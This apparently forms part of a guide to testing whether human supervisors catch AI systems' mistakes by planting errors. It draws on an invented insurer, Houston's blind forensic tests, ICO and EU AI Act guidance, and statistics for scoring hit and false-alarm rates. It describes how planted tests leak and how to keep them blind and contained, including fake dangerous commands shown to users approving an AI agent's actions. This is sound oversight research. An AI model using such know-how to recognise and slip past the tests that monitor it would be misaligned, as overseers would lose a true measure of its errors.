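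A few mistakes in the answer key can greatly distort a test's results. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether AI models can review code for computer hardware. The full set contained 120 pairs of modules (self-contained pieces of code), each with one faulty and one correct module. But in six pairs, the supposedly faulty module worked just as well as the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulation software. Models that accepted these six modules were right, but their answers were counted as missed bugs and made up half of all the apparent misses.

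Correct decisions planted as errors by mistake lower the scores of good supervisors most. Suppose a reviewer catches 98% of errors, but 5% of the planted "errors" are actually correct decisions, which she lets pass. Her measured hit rate falls to about 93%, and she appears to miss errors more than three times as often as she really does.

At the insurer, two experts could decide each case independently, without knowing what the tester changed, and the tester could drop any case on which they disagree. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes borderline cases, where reviewers probably make many of their real mistakes. Each case should also contain only one error, because otherwise nobody can tell which error a reviewer's objection refers to. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports a manual check that each of its 42 altered texts contained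 exactly one intended error.

Language models can write plausible errors quickly, but someone has to check that they are errors. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) points out that when a tester alters a correct answer by a fixed rule, a program can confirm the alteration by comparing the two texts, but when a model freely writes a wrong answer, a person has to read it to establish that it is wrong. *BugGen 2.0* (Luu, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods for hardware code. Ordinary algorithms choose where to put the bug and confirm that it makes at least two tests fail, while a language model writes only the faulty passage.

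### Making the case look like the software's own work

A planted error has to be consistent with the rest of the case. If the insurer's tester changes a diagnosis code but leaves the old diagnosis in the letter to the customer, a reviewer may notice the mismatch without judging the decision. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) dealt with this problem in a system that answers questions by searching a database. The researchers corrupted a search, ran it, and had the model write a new answer from the wrong results, so that the text agreed with those results.

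To resemble a real error, an inserted error must fit the surrounding text as well as sound natural. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters examined 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into scientific papers. Only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated, but 34% did not fit well with the sentences around them.

Testers can also compare planted and real errors statistically. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared the title length, number of authors and year of planted and real false citations, and found no significant difference for six of nine types of error. But it had only about five to 20 real examples of each type, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

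The supervisor must also believe that the error came from the software. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had, then asked all of them for their own mark.

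When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points away if they believed an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points to this distance, or 22% of the average under the human label. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers were less likely to correct a harsh mark from an AI. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

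If the insurer disguised a planted denial as a colleague's mistake, its reviewers might therefore correct it more readily than the software's real mistakes. The insurer should also plant both wrongful denials and wrongful payments, because reviewers may treat harsh and generous errors differently. It shouldn't exempt reviewers who are comfortable with technology. In the experiment, the effect was clear among teachers who rated their technological literacy highly and close to zero among the others, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

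The experiment was a survey in which each teacher judged one exercise and the marks affected no real student. It measured how far teachers moved the mark, and some may have noticed the error but corrected it only partly. Still, to make the error plausible, the researchers designed the exercises with three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist, and had ChatGPT grade them to check that it made similar mistakes.

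### Adding control cases and retiring old ones

Control cases should go through the same preparation as the planted errors. If reviewers object to the controls too, they may be reacting to signs of tampering or may object to many cases in general. Mahmud's pairs were similar. Each faulty module had a correct counterpart with the same specification, and no model saw both when judging whether one was faulty. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules but also 41% of the correct ones.

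The same model identified the actual defect in only 41% of the faulty modules, so many of its apparent catches were correct verdicts given for wrong or vague reasons. If a supervisor's job is to correct errors, the tester should ask the supervisor what was wrong before counting an objection as a catch.

Once reviewers learn what a planted error was, they may recognise it next time or tell their colleagues. The tester should therefore retire it and write a new version that contains the same mistake but changes, for example, the customer and treatment. Experts have to confirm the new version too, because one policy may cover a treatment that another excludes.

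Testers should retire each case after a fixed number of uses, regardless of how reviewers did on it. If they keep the cases that most people missed, the test becomes harder each year and reviewers appear to get worse. Mahmud built a challenge set for future models from the 22 pairs that at least half of the 12 models got wrong, and warns that it does not give an unbiased estimate for the models used to select the pairs.

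### A working example from a programming course

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) describe a system that automatically planted errors while people worked. They used it in 2025 in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland and analysed 2,636 sessions from 917 students. The students described a programming task in plain language, and an AI model wrote the code. The system ran the code against hidden tests before the student saw it.

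If the code failed, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the system instructed the same model to insert a realistic bug. The model produced five variants, and the student received the first one that compiled but failed the hidden tests. In one task, the program had to sort part of a list, and the faulty version started a loop in the wrong place. If none of the five variants met both conditions, the student received the correct code. The researchers did not try more variants because this would have slowed the responses. In a blind check, an unusual delay could also make a supervisor suspicious.

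Pădurean and colleagues built the system for teaching, and it did not measure whether students noticed errors. Nearly all the code students received was faulty. The instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code carefully. When they ran the code, the platform reported any failure.

An organisation could adapt the method for a blind check by giving the supervisor no warning, planting errors only rarely and choosing bugs that pass the tests the supervisor can see but fail hidden ones. The hidden tests are harder to arrange, because the organisation must know the right answer before the supervisor sees the case. The insurer doesn't have that answer for a new claim, but it could alter old claims that experts have already settled.

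### Are planted errors too easy?

The main objection to planted errors is that they are easier to find than real ones. Mahmud tested this on 42 hardware designs, each with both a real bug made by an AI code generator and a simple planted one, such as a reversed comparison. Twelve AI models, not people, reviewed the designs and made 504 judgements on each kind of bug. They missed the real bug in 28 judgements and the planted one in nine. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible detail, whereas a real one sits in generated code that looks right.

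The models missed real bugs three times as often as planted ones, although the hit rates look similar, at 94% and 98%. An organisation that used the planted bugs to estimate how many real ones escape would get about a third of the true number.

Other comparisons found larger gaps. In the study of database answers, automated checks stopped 70–90% of the planted errors that required a language model's judgement, and every planted error covered by a fixed rule. But they stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system produced on its own. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) asked AI models to locate false statements in descriptions of images. On a scale from 0 to 1, one leading model scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones. Scores on planted errors still gave some indication of which models were better.

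Some of these gaps may come from planting the wrong kinds of error. *DataTrace* (2026) compared planted faults in data-processing systems with real incidents. Almost all the real incidents were logic errors that produced no error message, while many of the planted faults were structural and some had obvious symptoms.

All of this evidence concerns AI models or automated checks. The classroom study offers some evidence about people, since students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after a planted bug than after a natural one. But they already knew the code had failed, and many natural bugs came from their own unclear instructions. The result shows that the planted bugs were easier to repair, but they may not have been easier to notice.

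If planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, the measured hit rate is an upper limit on the hit rate for real errors. A low score is still worrying, because supervisors who miss obvious errors are unlikely to catch subtle ones. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, a result made more worrying because the danger was obvious. A high score is reassuring only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones, since a tester who wants to embarrass the reviewers can write errors that nobody could reasonably catch.

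### Reusing real errors and checking with a second review

The simplest remedy is to reuse errors that the software has really made, with the names and dates changed. Escaped errors are particularly useful because they have already fooled a supervisor, but a test made only of these would be too hard. Suppose that half of the insurer's 100 monthly errors are easy, and reviewers catch 90% of them, while the other half are hard, and reviewers catch 30%:

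| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the software | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Caught | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Escaped | 5 | 35 | 40 |

The true hit rate is 60%. If the tester reuses only escaped errors, seven out of eight are hard and the expected score is 37.5%. If the tester reuses only errors that reviewers caught, the expected score is 75%. A mix of 60 caught errors to 40 escaped ones would give the right score, but the tester would already need to know the hit rate to choose that mix. Instead, the insurer can report the two scores separately. The true rate should lie between them if the errors the insurer has on file are typical of each group. This is doubtful for escaped errors, because most of them are never discovered.

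When there are too few real errors, the tester can provoke more. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for false statements by AI systems, describes "semi-natural" errors, which a system makes by itself under conditions chosen to make mistakes more likely. For instance, the insurer could run its software on claims with a missing document and keep the wrong decisions as test cases. These errors would look like the software's own work because the software would have made them, but the mix of errors would still depend on the conditions chosen.

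Language models can also write new errors based on real ones. *RXSynth* (2026) generates software bugs this way, giving the model complete examples of faulty code and its repair. It cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which bug detectors performed better when trained on a smaller set of artificial bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones than on a larger unselected set. Similarity probably matters at least as much in testing as in training.

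A blind second review can then check whether the planted errors were realistic. Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors. A second review of 4,000 real decisions, including ones the reviewers rejected, finds 20 errors, of which the reviewers had caught eight. That 40% hit rate suggests that the planted errors were too easy to catch. But with only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%, so the true rate could still be 60%.

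The kinds of error found may be more informative than the rate. If eight of the 12 missed errors are omissions and the tester planted no omissions, the next set should include some. The second reviewers should also have different training from the first, or they may overlook the same things. In Litvak's experiment, the AI systems together caught more errors than the best one alone because each missed different errors.

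## Keeping the checks blind, safe and fair to the people tested

Even a realistic planted error measures little if reviewers know when to expect it, and it can do real damage if they miss it and the decision is issued. People also tend to work differently when they recognise a test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 national study that sent laboratories some samples labelled as tests and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories seemed to make more errors on the disguised samples, both false positives and false negatives.

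### Drawing the test times at random

A check on the first Monday of every month would soon stop being a surprise. Choosing one random day each month is better, but reviewers can still partly predict when the check will come. In a month with 20 working days, the chance of a check is one in 20 on the first day. If none has come before the eleventh day, the chance that day is one in ten, and if none has come before the last day, a check is certain. Once the check has come, reviewers can relax until the next month.

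To avoid this, the tester can keep the chance of a test constant. Suppose the invented insurer wants about 50 planted errors among its 20,000 monthly decisions. Before each case, the software that fills the queue makes a random draw with a 1-in-400 chance of inserting a test. If q is this chance, the probability that a reviewer sees no test in the next n cases is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The formula does not include the time since the last test, so a reviewer who has just had a test and a reviewer who has gone three weeks without one both have a 22% chance of getting at least one test in their next 100 cases.

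The drawback is that some reviewers get more tests than others. If ten reviewers share the insurer's work equally, each gets five tests a month on average. But in any given month, a reviewer has a 4% chance of getting one or none and a 3% chance of getting ten or more. It is better to run the checks for longer than to add tests at the end of the month for reviewers who have had few, because reviewers who had seen no tests would learn to expect some.

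The draw should also cover every shift. If the tester plants cases by hand during office hours, the night staff will eventually work out that nobody tests them. For a supervisor who watches a system continuously, the tester can set a constant chance of a test per minute instead of per case.

### How supervisors recognise test cases

Random timing does not help if the test case looks odd. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory that examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has run blind tests since 2015 and counted how many its analysts recognised. The analysts identify drugs or compare bullets rather than supervise software, but they too work through long queues of similar cases. A separate quality division invents a case with a known answer, packs the evidence as the police would and sends it through the police property room.

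By the end of 2018, the analysts had completed 901 test cases, all of them satisfactorily, and had recognised 51. In 40 of the 901, firearms examiners knew that they were taking part in a check. The table covers the other 861:

| Type of work | Tests completed | Tests recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 | 9% |
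| Blood and urine | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| DNA, phones, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Many of the clues that revealed a test were unrelated to the scientific question. Several blood kits had consecutive case numbers and ended up in the same batch. Some forms were too neatly written to have come from a police officer, so the quality staff began to write messily or with the wrong hand. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical measurements, so supervisors now give such tests to people who sit apart. In another case, the record of who had handled an item listed the quality division. One examiner correctly suspected that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun before.

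The insurer's planted claims could have similar flaws, such as a number out of sequence, no earlier correspondence or the tester's name in the editing history. A reviewer might also phone the clinic and learn that it has no such patient. The Houston laboratory addresses this problem by getting permission from the police officers named on its test requests and telling them about each test, so that they don't deny having sent the case if an analyst calls.

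Instant feedback can also help reviewers spot future tests. If they learn straight after a decision that the case was a test, they can look for anything unusual about it and tell their colleagues. The insurer could instead report results once a quarter and stop using the cases it has revealed.

Houston also pays its analysts to find leaks. They receive a Starbucks gift card for correctly reporting a test and pay one dollar for a wrong report. They must give their reasons, which the quality staff use to improve later tests. This is a good way to find flaws, but the 51 reports are not a reliable count of the tests that analysts recognised. Some analysts may have recognised a test without reporting it, and others may have guessed correctly. If the gift card were worth $5, an analyst could expect to gain by reporting any case they thought had more than a one in six chance of being a test.

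A monthly target can also make blind tests easier to predict. In 2018 the laboratory aimed for tests equal to about 5% of each section's casework, which meant 30 a month for seized drugs but only one for firearms. If a section runs exactly one test a month, examiners who recognise that test know they won't get another until the next month.

### Asking supervisors to guess

A more systematic way to look for leaks is to ask reviewers which past cases they think were tests and compare their guesses with chance. But the chance level is easy to get wrong. Only one in 400 of the insurer's cases is a planted error, but there are 50 planted errors and 100 real ones, so one error in three is planted. A reviewer who guesses that every error she sees is a test will be right a third of the time even if nothing has leaked.

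Control cases weaken this clue because they are tests that contain no error. Houston uses them too. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 of the 317 blind blood samples Houston submitted up to July 2018 were negative.

The insurer can remove the clue from the guessing test by showing reviewers pairs of past errors, one planted and one real, and asking which was planted. Somebody who guesses blindly will be right half the time. Suppose the reviewers judge 200 pairs and are right about 130, or 65%. If they know the answer in a share k of the pairs and guess in the rest, the expected share of right answers is

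k + (1 − k)/2

Setting this equal to 65% gives k = 30%, so the reviewers seem to recognise about three planted errors in ten. Without a leak, they would get more than 114 pairs right only about one time in 50. This calculation treats the guesses as independent, which they are not if reviewers have compared notes. The tester can also pair control cases with ordinary correct decisions to find out whether preparing a case leaves traces.

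Reviewers make these guesses when they are looking for clues, so they may notice clues they missed during ordinary work. A button for reporting suspected tests on the spot would avoid this problem, but it would remind reviewers of the tests all day. If reviewers report some on the spot, the insurer should give its results with and without those cases. For example, if reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors but recognised six of the 30 as tests beforehand, excluding those six lowers the hit rate from 60% to 55% (24 of 44).

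### Stopping a missed error before it does harm

The Houston laboratory has to keep test evidence out of real investigations. For fingerprint tests, staff volunteers have their prints in a local police database under false names. The test cases involve only property crimes and other non-violent offences, because the laboratory searches prints from those crimes only in the local database. Analysts also compare unknown DNA profiles with an internal list that includes the staff and purchased samples, which keeps test profiles out of the national DNA database. Police normally enter cartridge cases in a national ballistics database before the laboratory receives them. According to *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), the quality staff imitate the packaging from this step but skip the database entry.

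The tester also needs a reliable way to find the test items again. Houston marks some bullets with ultraviolet ink that the examiners cannot see. But in 12 of 570 determinations, nobody could establish the right answer afterwards because the bullets had no mark or the ink had rubbed off. If the insurer lost track of a planted denial, a customer could receive it.

For a queue of decisions, containment could work like this:

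1. The tester copies a settled claim and gives it an invented customer, with a postal address and bank account that the insurer controls.
2. The tester adds the case number to a register that reviewers cannot see, and the software puts the case in the queue.
3. The reviewer decides the case and sees the usual confirmation.
4. Before any letter or payment leaves the company, a program compares the case with the register and holds back every test, whatever the reviewer decided. If the program cannot read the register, it holds back everything.
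5. The tester records the result, removes the case from the company's statistics and confirms that no planted case is missing.

The program has to hold back objections as well as approvals, because an objection might start a fraud investigation. The invented address is a second safeguard. If the program fails, the letter comes back to the insurer and harms nobody. If the developer trains the software on reviewers' approvals, the tester must also keep the planted errors out of the training data.

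An AI agent needs faster containment, because a command can take effect as soon as the user approves it. The test system should pause the agent and save its state before showing the planted prompt. The simplest method is to record the user's answer and run nothing, as Anthropic did in its study of permission prompts. The system then restores the saved state and continues with the agent's real next step. Otherwise, the agent might treat a rejection as feedback on its own plan and change that plan. If users can approve all similar commands in advance, the system must also cancel any such permission given during the test.

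If the tester does not run the approved command, the test stays blind only until the user looks for the result. Someone who approves the deletion of a folder and then finds it still there may realise that the prompt was a test. The tester can instead run the command in an isolated copy of the user's machine, where the folder does disappear. This copy must have no real passwords or outside connections, because any email or payment sent from it would be real. The test should end soon after the decision, before the user does much work in a copy that the tester will discard.

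Someone with the authority to reveal the test should also be on call. A user who believes an agent has just tried to delete the company's database may disconnect the servers or call in the security team, and the tester has to be able to stop that quickly.

### When a live test is too dangerous

A tester cannot safely create a steering fault on a public road to see whether the safety driver notices it, because the driver does not approve the car's actions beforehand and the tester therefore has no chance to block a harmful one. A simulator or closed track would be safe, but the driver would know that a fault was likely. Introducing the fault at a random minute during several uneventful hours would restore some of the surprise, but not the feeling that a mistake could kill someone.

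A test can be dangerous even if the supervisor passes it. In a hospital, a planted alarm could draw a nurse away from a patient who needs her. The hospital could instead plant errors in records that staff review later, when no patient is waiting, or run a blind second review of real cases. Neither would measure how quickly the nurse reacts on the ward. If nobody can test reaction speed safely, the hospital should report it as unmeasured and should not present a simulator score as the hit rate for real work.

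### Telling staff about the tests

The argument for full secrecy is that reviewers who know about the tests may look harder. Hundl and colleagues report that the reward scheme in Houston made analysts hyperaware of the programme. If an organisation uses an announced programme to estimate how well its supervisors performed last year, when there were no checks, the estimate could therefore be too high.

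But secrecy is hard to keep up for years. Houston's experience shows that many kinds of small slips can expose a test. Staff who discover a secret programme by accident have good reason to distrust the managers who approved it. Staff who do not know about the programme also cannot report its leaks or complain about a badly made case.

The case for secrecy is weaker still if the checks are permanent. Reviewers then always work knowing they may be tested, so any extra care this produces also protects real customers, and the measured hit rate applies for as long as the checks continue. Secrecy has a clearer advantage in a single measurement that lasts a few weeks. Even then, the insurer could announce that it will test reviewers at some point in the next year, which tells them very little about any particular week.

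The insurer should therefore tell its reviewers that tests happen, what they are for and who sees the results, but not when they happen or which errors they contain. A company should go further with customers who use its AI agent than with its employees, and ask for the customers' agreement before planting anything in their work.

Staff may be more willing to accept the tests if they also benefit from them. Houston's analysts can cite their results when they testify in court. The insurer's reviewers could use a low hit rate to argue for a smaller caseload.

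### Individual scores and disputed cases

Individual scores depend heavily on luck when each person gets only a few tests. A reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors in the long run has a 32% chance of catching no more than two out of five in a given month. If managers punished low monthly scores, they would often punish bad luck, and reviewers might object to everything to protect themselves. The insurer could publish results for the whole team and show each person's results only to that person.

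The way work is organised may also cause people to miss errors. In one Houston test, both a supervisor and an analyst overlooked a ticked box that requested fingerprint processing. The laboratory responded by having the technicians who deliver the evidence look for the tick as well.

The ICO writes in its guidance on individual rights in AI systems that reviewers must be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the software. This matters for control cases because reviewers who are penalised for objecting to a correct decision in a test may hesitate to object to a wrong one in real work.

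Reviewers also need a way to dispute the answer key, because the tester can be wrong. One Houston analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a test sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. At the end of each round, the insurer could show reviewers the cases and let them appeal to an expert who did not help write the cases. If the expert agrees with an appeal, the insurer should remove that case from everyone's score.

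The rules should also cover doubtful cases. Between 2015 and 2021, Houston's firearms examiners never wrongly matched or excluded a pair of test items, but they reported "inconclusive" in 225 of the 558 determinations that Neuman and colleagues analysed. The laboratory does not count an inconclusive result as an error if the evidence was too poor for a firm conclusion. The insurer's reviewers should know before the tests begin whether referring a doubtful claim to a colleague counts as a catch.

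### What the British regulator suggests

The ICO's audit toolkit is unclear about how its optional "mystery shopping exercises" work. According to the toolkit, the organisation provides misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, this means the reviewer would receive the misleading information only after objecting, so the exercise would test whether she sticks to her view.

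The ICO's earlier *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*, a consultation draft from February 2020, makes the intention clearer. It suggests periodically giving reviewers misleading data that should make them disagree with the AI, and tells organisations to document the exercise. The toolkit's entry on mystery shopping mentions neither the regular timing nor the documentation. The toolkit also lists the exercises under a control meant to stop reviewers from introducing errors into the system, whereas the draft used them to detect a lack of meaningful oversight. Neither text explains how many tests to run or how to stop an error that reviewers miss.

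The draft lists other checks of the reviewers, including a periodic assessment of how confident they are in overturning the AI's decisions. But a reviewer can be confident and still miss errors. When results are poor, the draft suggests retraining and reassessing whether reviewers have to make too many decisions in too little time.

Later guidance has moved away from planted errors. The monitoring section of the ICO's AI guidance does not mention mystery shopping and recommends analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject the system's output. In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions that significantly affect people. One chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out when human involvement is meaningful. The person must review the decision in time to change it, understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority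 to alter the outcome. These requirements apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks of the software are not enough.

These criteria describe what reviewers do and what powers they have, but a reviewer could meet all of them and still miss half the errors. The chapter does not mention planted errors. Another chapter, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), advises organisations to monitor the outcomes when people challenge a decision and ask for a human review. The ICO considers that if reviewers often change these decisions, there may be a problem with the software. The advice does not cover errors that nobody challenges.

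The guidance may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due in the summer and that a statutory code of practice was not expected to take effect until 2027. But in *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising dated 13 November 2026, the regulator (by then renamed the Information Commission) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

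There would be good reasons to include a test in the final version. An ICO impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator also asked for evidence on AI agents in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator cited human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging way to control the agents. A planted command would show whether the people who approve such actions notice a dangerous one.

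### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 does not call for blind checks either. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 4, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, says the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect and address anomalies, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system.

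The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from biometric data. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 14*, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can make exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation may catch more errors, but it does not show how many both people miss.

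These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start date. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce once the duties apply. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses this difficulty and criticises the law's focus on the companies that provide AI systems, because the bias also depends on a system's design and the context in which people use it. A supervisor can sincerely claim to be aware of automation bias and still approve wrong decisions. An organisation that has to show its oversight is effective would have stronger evidence if it reported how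 many planted errors its supervisors caught, although Article 14 does not require it to measure this.

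## Scoring the checks and deciding how many are needed

If the invented insurer's reviewers catch 18 of 30 planted errors, their measured hit rate is 60%. Another 30 errors could easily have given 50% or 70%, so before reporting the figure, the insurer needs to know how far off it could be by chance.

Whoever runs the check should also test the scoring rules on a few made-up records before it starts. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a comparison of AI systems that review computer code, reports that scoring by hand had produced six findings from four empty answers.

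### The margin of error

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If the insurer repeated the whole check many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true hit rate. For x catches among n planted errors, with p = x/n, the Wilson interval is

(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± [1.96√n/(n + 3.84)] × √(p(1 − p) + 0.96/n)

For 18 out of 30, this gives 58.9% ± 16.5 points, or about 42% to 75%. The reviewers may therefore miss anything from a quarter of the errors to more than half.

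Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), but it works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If the reviewers caught 29 of 30 errors, its upper limit would be 103%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 99%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the simple formula is also erratic in the middle of the range. When the true rate is 50%, its intervals contain that rate 95.1% of the time with 17 cases but only 90.4% with 18. They recommend the Wilson interval or a similar one, the Jeffreys interval, for samples of 40 or fewer.

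The simple formula is still good enough for planning. Rearranged, it gives the number of cases needed for a margin of d on either side:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

If the true hit rate is 60%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 92 planted errors. Estimating it to within five points takes about 369, because halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases. At 50 planted errors a month, the insurer would have the first estimate in less than two months and the second in about seven and a half.

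### When reviewers miss nothing

Suppose the reviewers catch all 30 planted errors. If they miss a share m of errors in the long run, the chance that they miss none in n tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. With n = 30, this chance is 5% when m is 9.5%, so a perfect score in 30 tests is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation: if none of n planted errors is missed, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples larger than 30 to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. To show a miss rate below 1%, the insurer would need about 300 planted errors with no misses.

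The same rule applies to deciding whether software needs supervision at all. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that anyone who wants to stop reviewing an AI system's work should first audit about 3/q outputs and find no errors, where q is the error rate below which review is not worthwhile. In Lijo's experiment, an AI model drafted 140 short financial briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below 2.1% if the briefs count as independent.

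The upper limit is a cautious bound and a poor estimate of the miss rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in further calculations to be conservative can backfire. For example, one team might miss none of 30 errors while another misses four of 50. If the insurer used the upper limit of 10% for the first team and the observed rate of 8% for the second, it would send extra training to the team that missed nothing.

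### Thirty results from five errors

These formulas assume that the results are independent. They would be wrong if the insurer wrote only five errors and showed each one to six reviewers, because an error that fools one reviewer will often fool the others.

Kwon had this problem when running each AI code reviewer three times on the same eight pieces of code. One reviewer found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. Treating the runs as independent gave a p-value of 0.017, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time. But in 21 of the 32 combinations of reviewer and code, all three runs had the same outcome, so the repeats added little information. When Kwon compared the reviewers by piece of code, the p-value rose to 0.0625, above the usual limit of 0.05. Kwon concludes that the study needed 12 to 25 pieces of code, and that more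 repeats would not have helped.

The loss of information can be estimated. If m reviewers see each error and ρ is the correlation between their results on the same error, the number of results that the sample is really worth is

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 30 results come from six reviewers per error, and results for the same error have a correlation of 0.4, the sample is equivalent to ten independent results. The 95% interval around 60% then runs from 31% to 83%. Thirty different errors are harder to write than five but give a much better measurement.

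Results from the same reviewer also resemble one another. Lijo simulated studies of 16 workers who did 15 tasks each. The 95% confidence intervals calculated as if the tasks were independent contained the true value only 88% of the time. A method that left out one worker at a time and recalculated the result reached 95%. Lijo's 140 correct briefs have the same problem because they came from only 20 sets of company filings. Lijo calls it generous to count them as independent.

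### Why the insurer also needs control cases

Rejecting every decision would catch every error, and less extreme versions of this can look like excellent supervision until someone counts the false alarms.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes AI agents that write software to analyse X-ray observations, with another AI model reviewing their code. To test the review, the researchers planted defects and also submitted 69 control changes without a planted defect. Their chosen reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 46 of the 47 defects that reached it (98%), but it also rejected 40 of the 69 controls. Someone who saw only the hit rate would not have known about these false rejections. The researchers accepted them because each one used up only one of the coding agent's five attempts and required one more review. Most of the objections were also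 about real weaknesses in the controls.

A false alarm at an insurer does more harm, since it delays a customer's payment or takes up an expert's time. Suppose the reviewers reject three of 60 control cases, a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a normal month with 19,900 correct decisions, the same rate would produce 995 wrong rejections.

The insurer can compare this with its own log. If the log contains only about 260 objections a month, the false-alarm rate in ordinary work cannot exceed about 1.3%. The control cases would then probably look more suspicious than ordinary correct decisions, and the planted errors might too.

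### Separating skill from readiness to object

Suppose the manager tells reviewers to be more careful, and the hit rate rises from 60% to 80%. The reviewers may have become better at recognising errors, or they may only be objecting more often. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the hit rate reflects both, and that subtracting the false-alarm rate from it does not separate them.

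Signal detection theory separates them by assuming that each case gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong decisions look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct decisions look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer objects when the impression passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and correct decisions. The response criterion, written c, shows where the threshold lies:

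d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) below which that share of the curve lies. Half of the curve lies below 0, for example, so z(0.50) = 0. For the insurer's reviewers, z(H) = z(0.60) = 0.25 and z(F) = z(0.05) = −1.64, so d′ is about 1.90 and c about 0.70.

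A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong decisions from correct ones. A c of 0 means that the reviewer leans neither way, a positive c means that the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before objecting, and a negative c means that a little is enough. The 80% hit rate could have come about in either of the ways shown in the second and third rows:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
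|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the manager's talk | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Reviewers object more readily | 80% | 14.5% | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| Reviewers recognise errors better | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Reviewers reject 60% at random | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |

In the second row, reviewers catch 20 more of a month's 100 errors but also wrongly reject about 1,900 more correct decisions.

The distinction affects what the insurer should do about a low hit rate. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to report a fault, and remedies for that would fail if they had instead become worse at seeing faults. If c is high, the insurer could tell reviewers that nobody will blame them for delays, since Gaube and colleagues say that the perceived downsides of intervening affect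 how supervisors interpret warning signs. If d′ is low, reviewers need better information, more time or more training.

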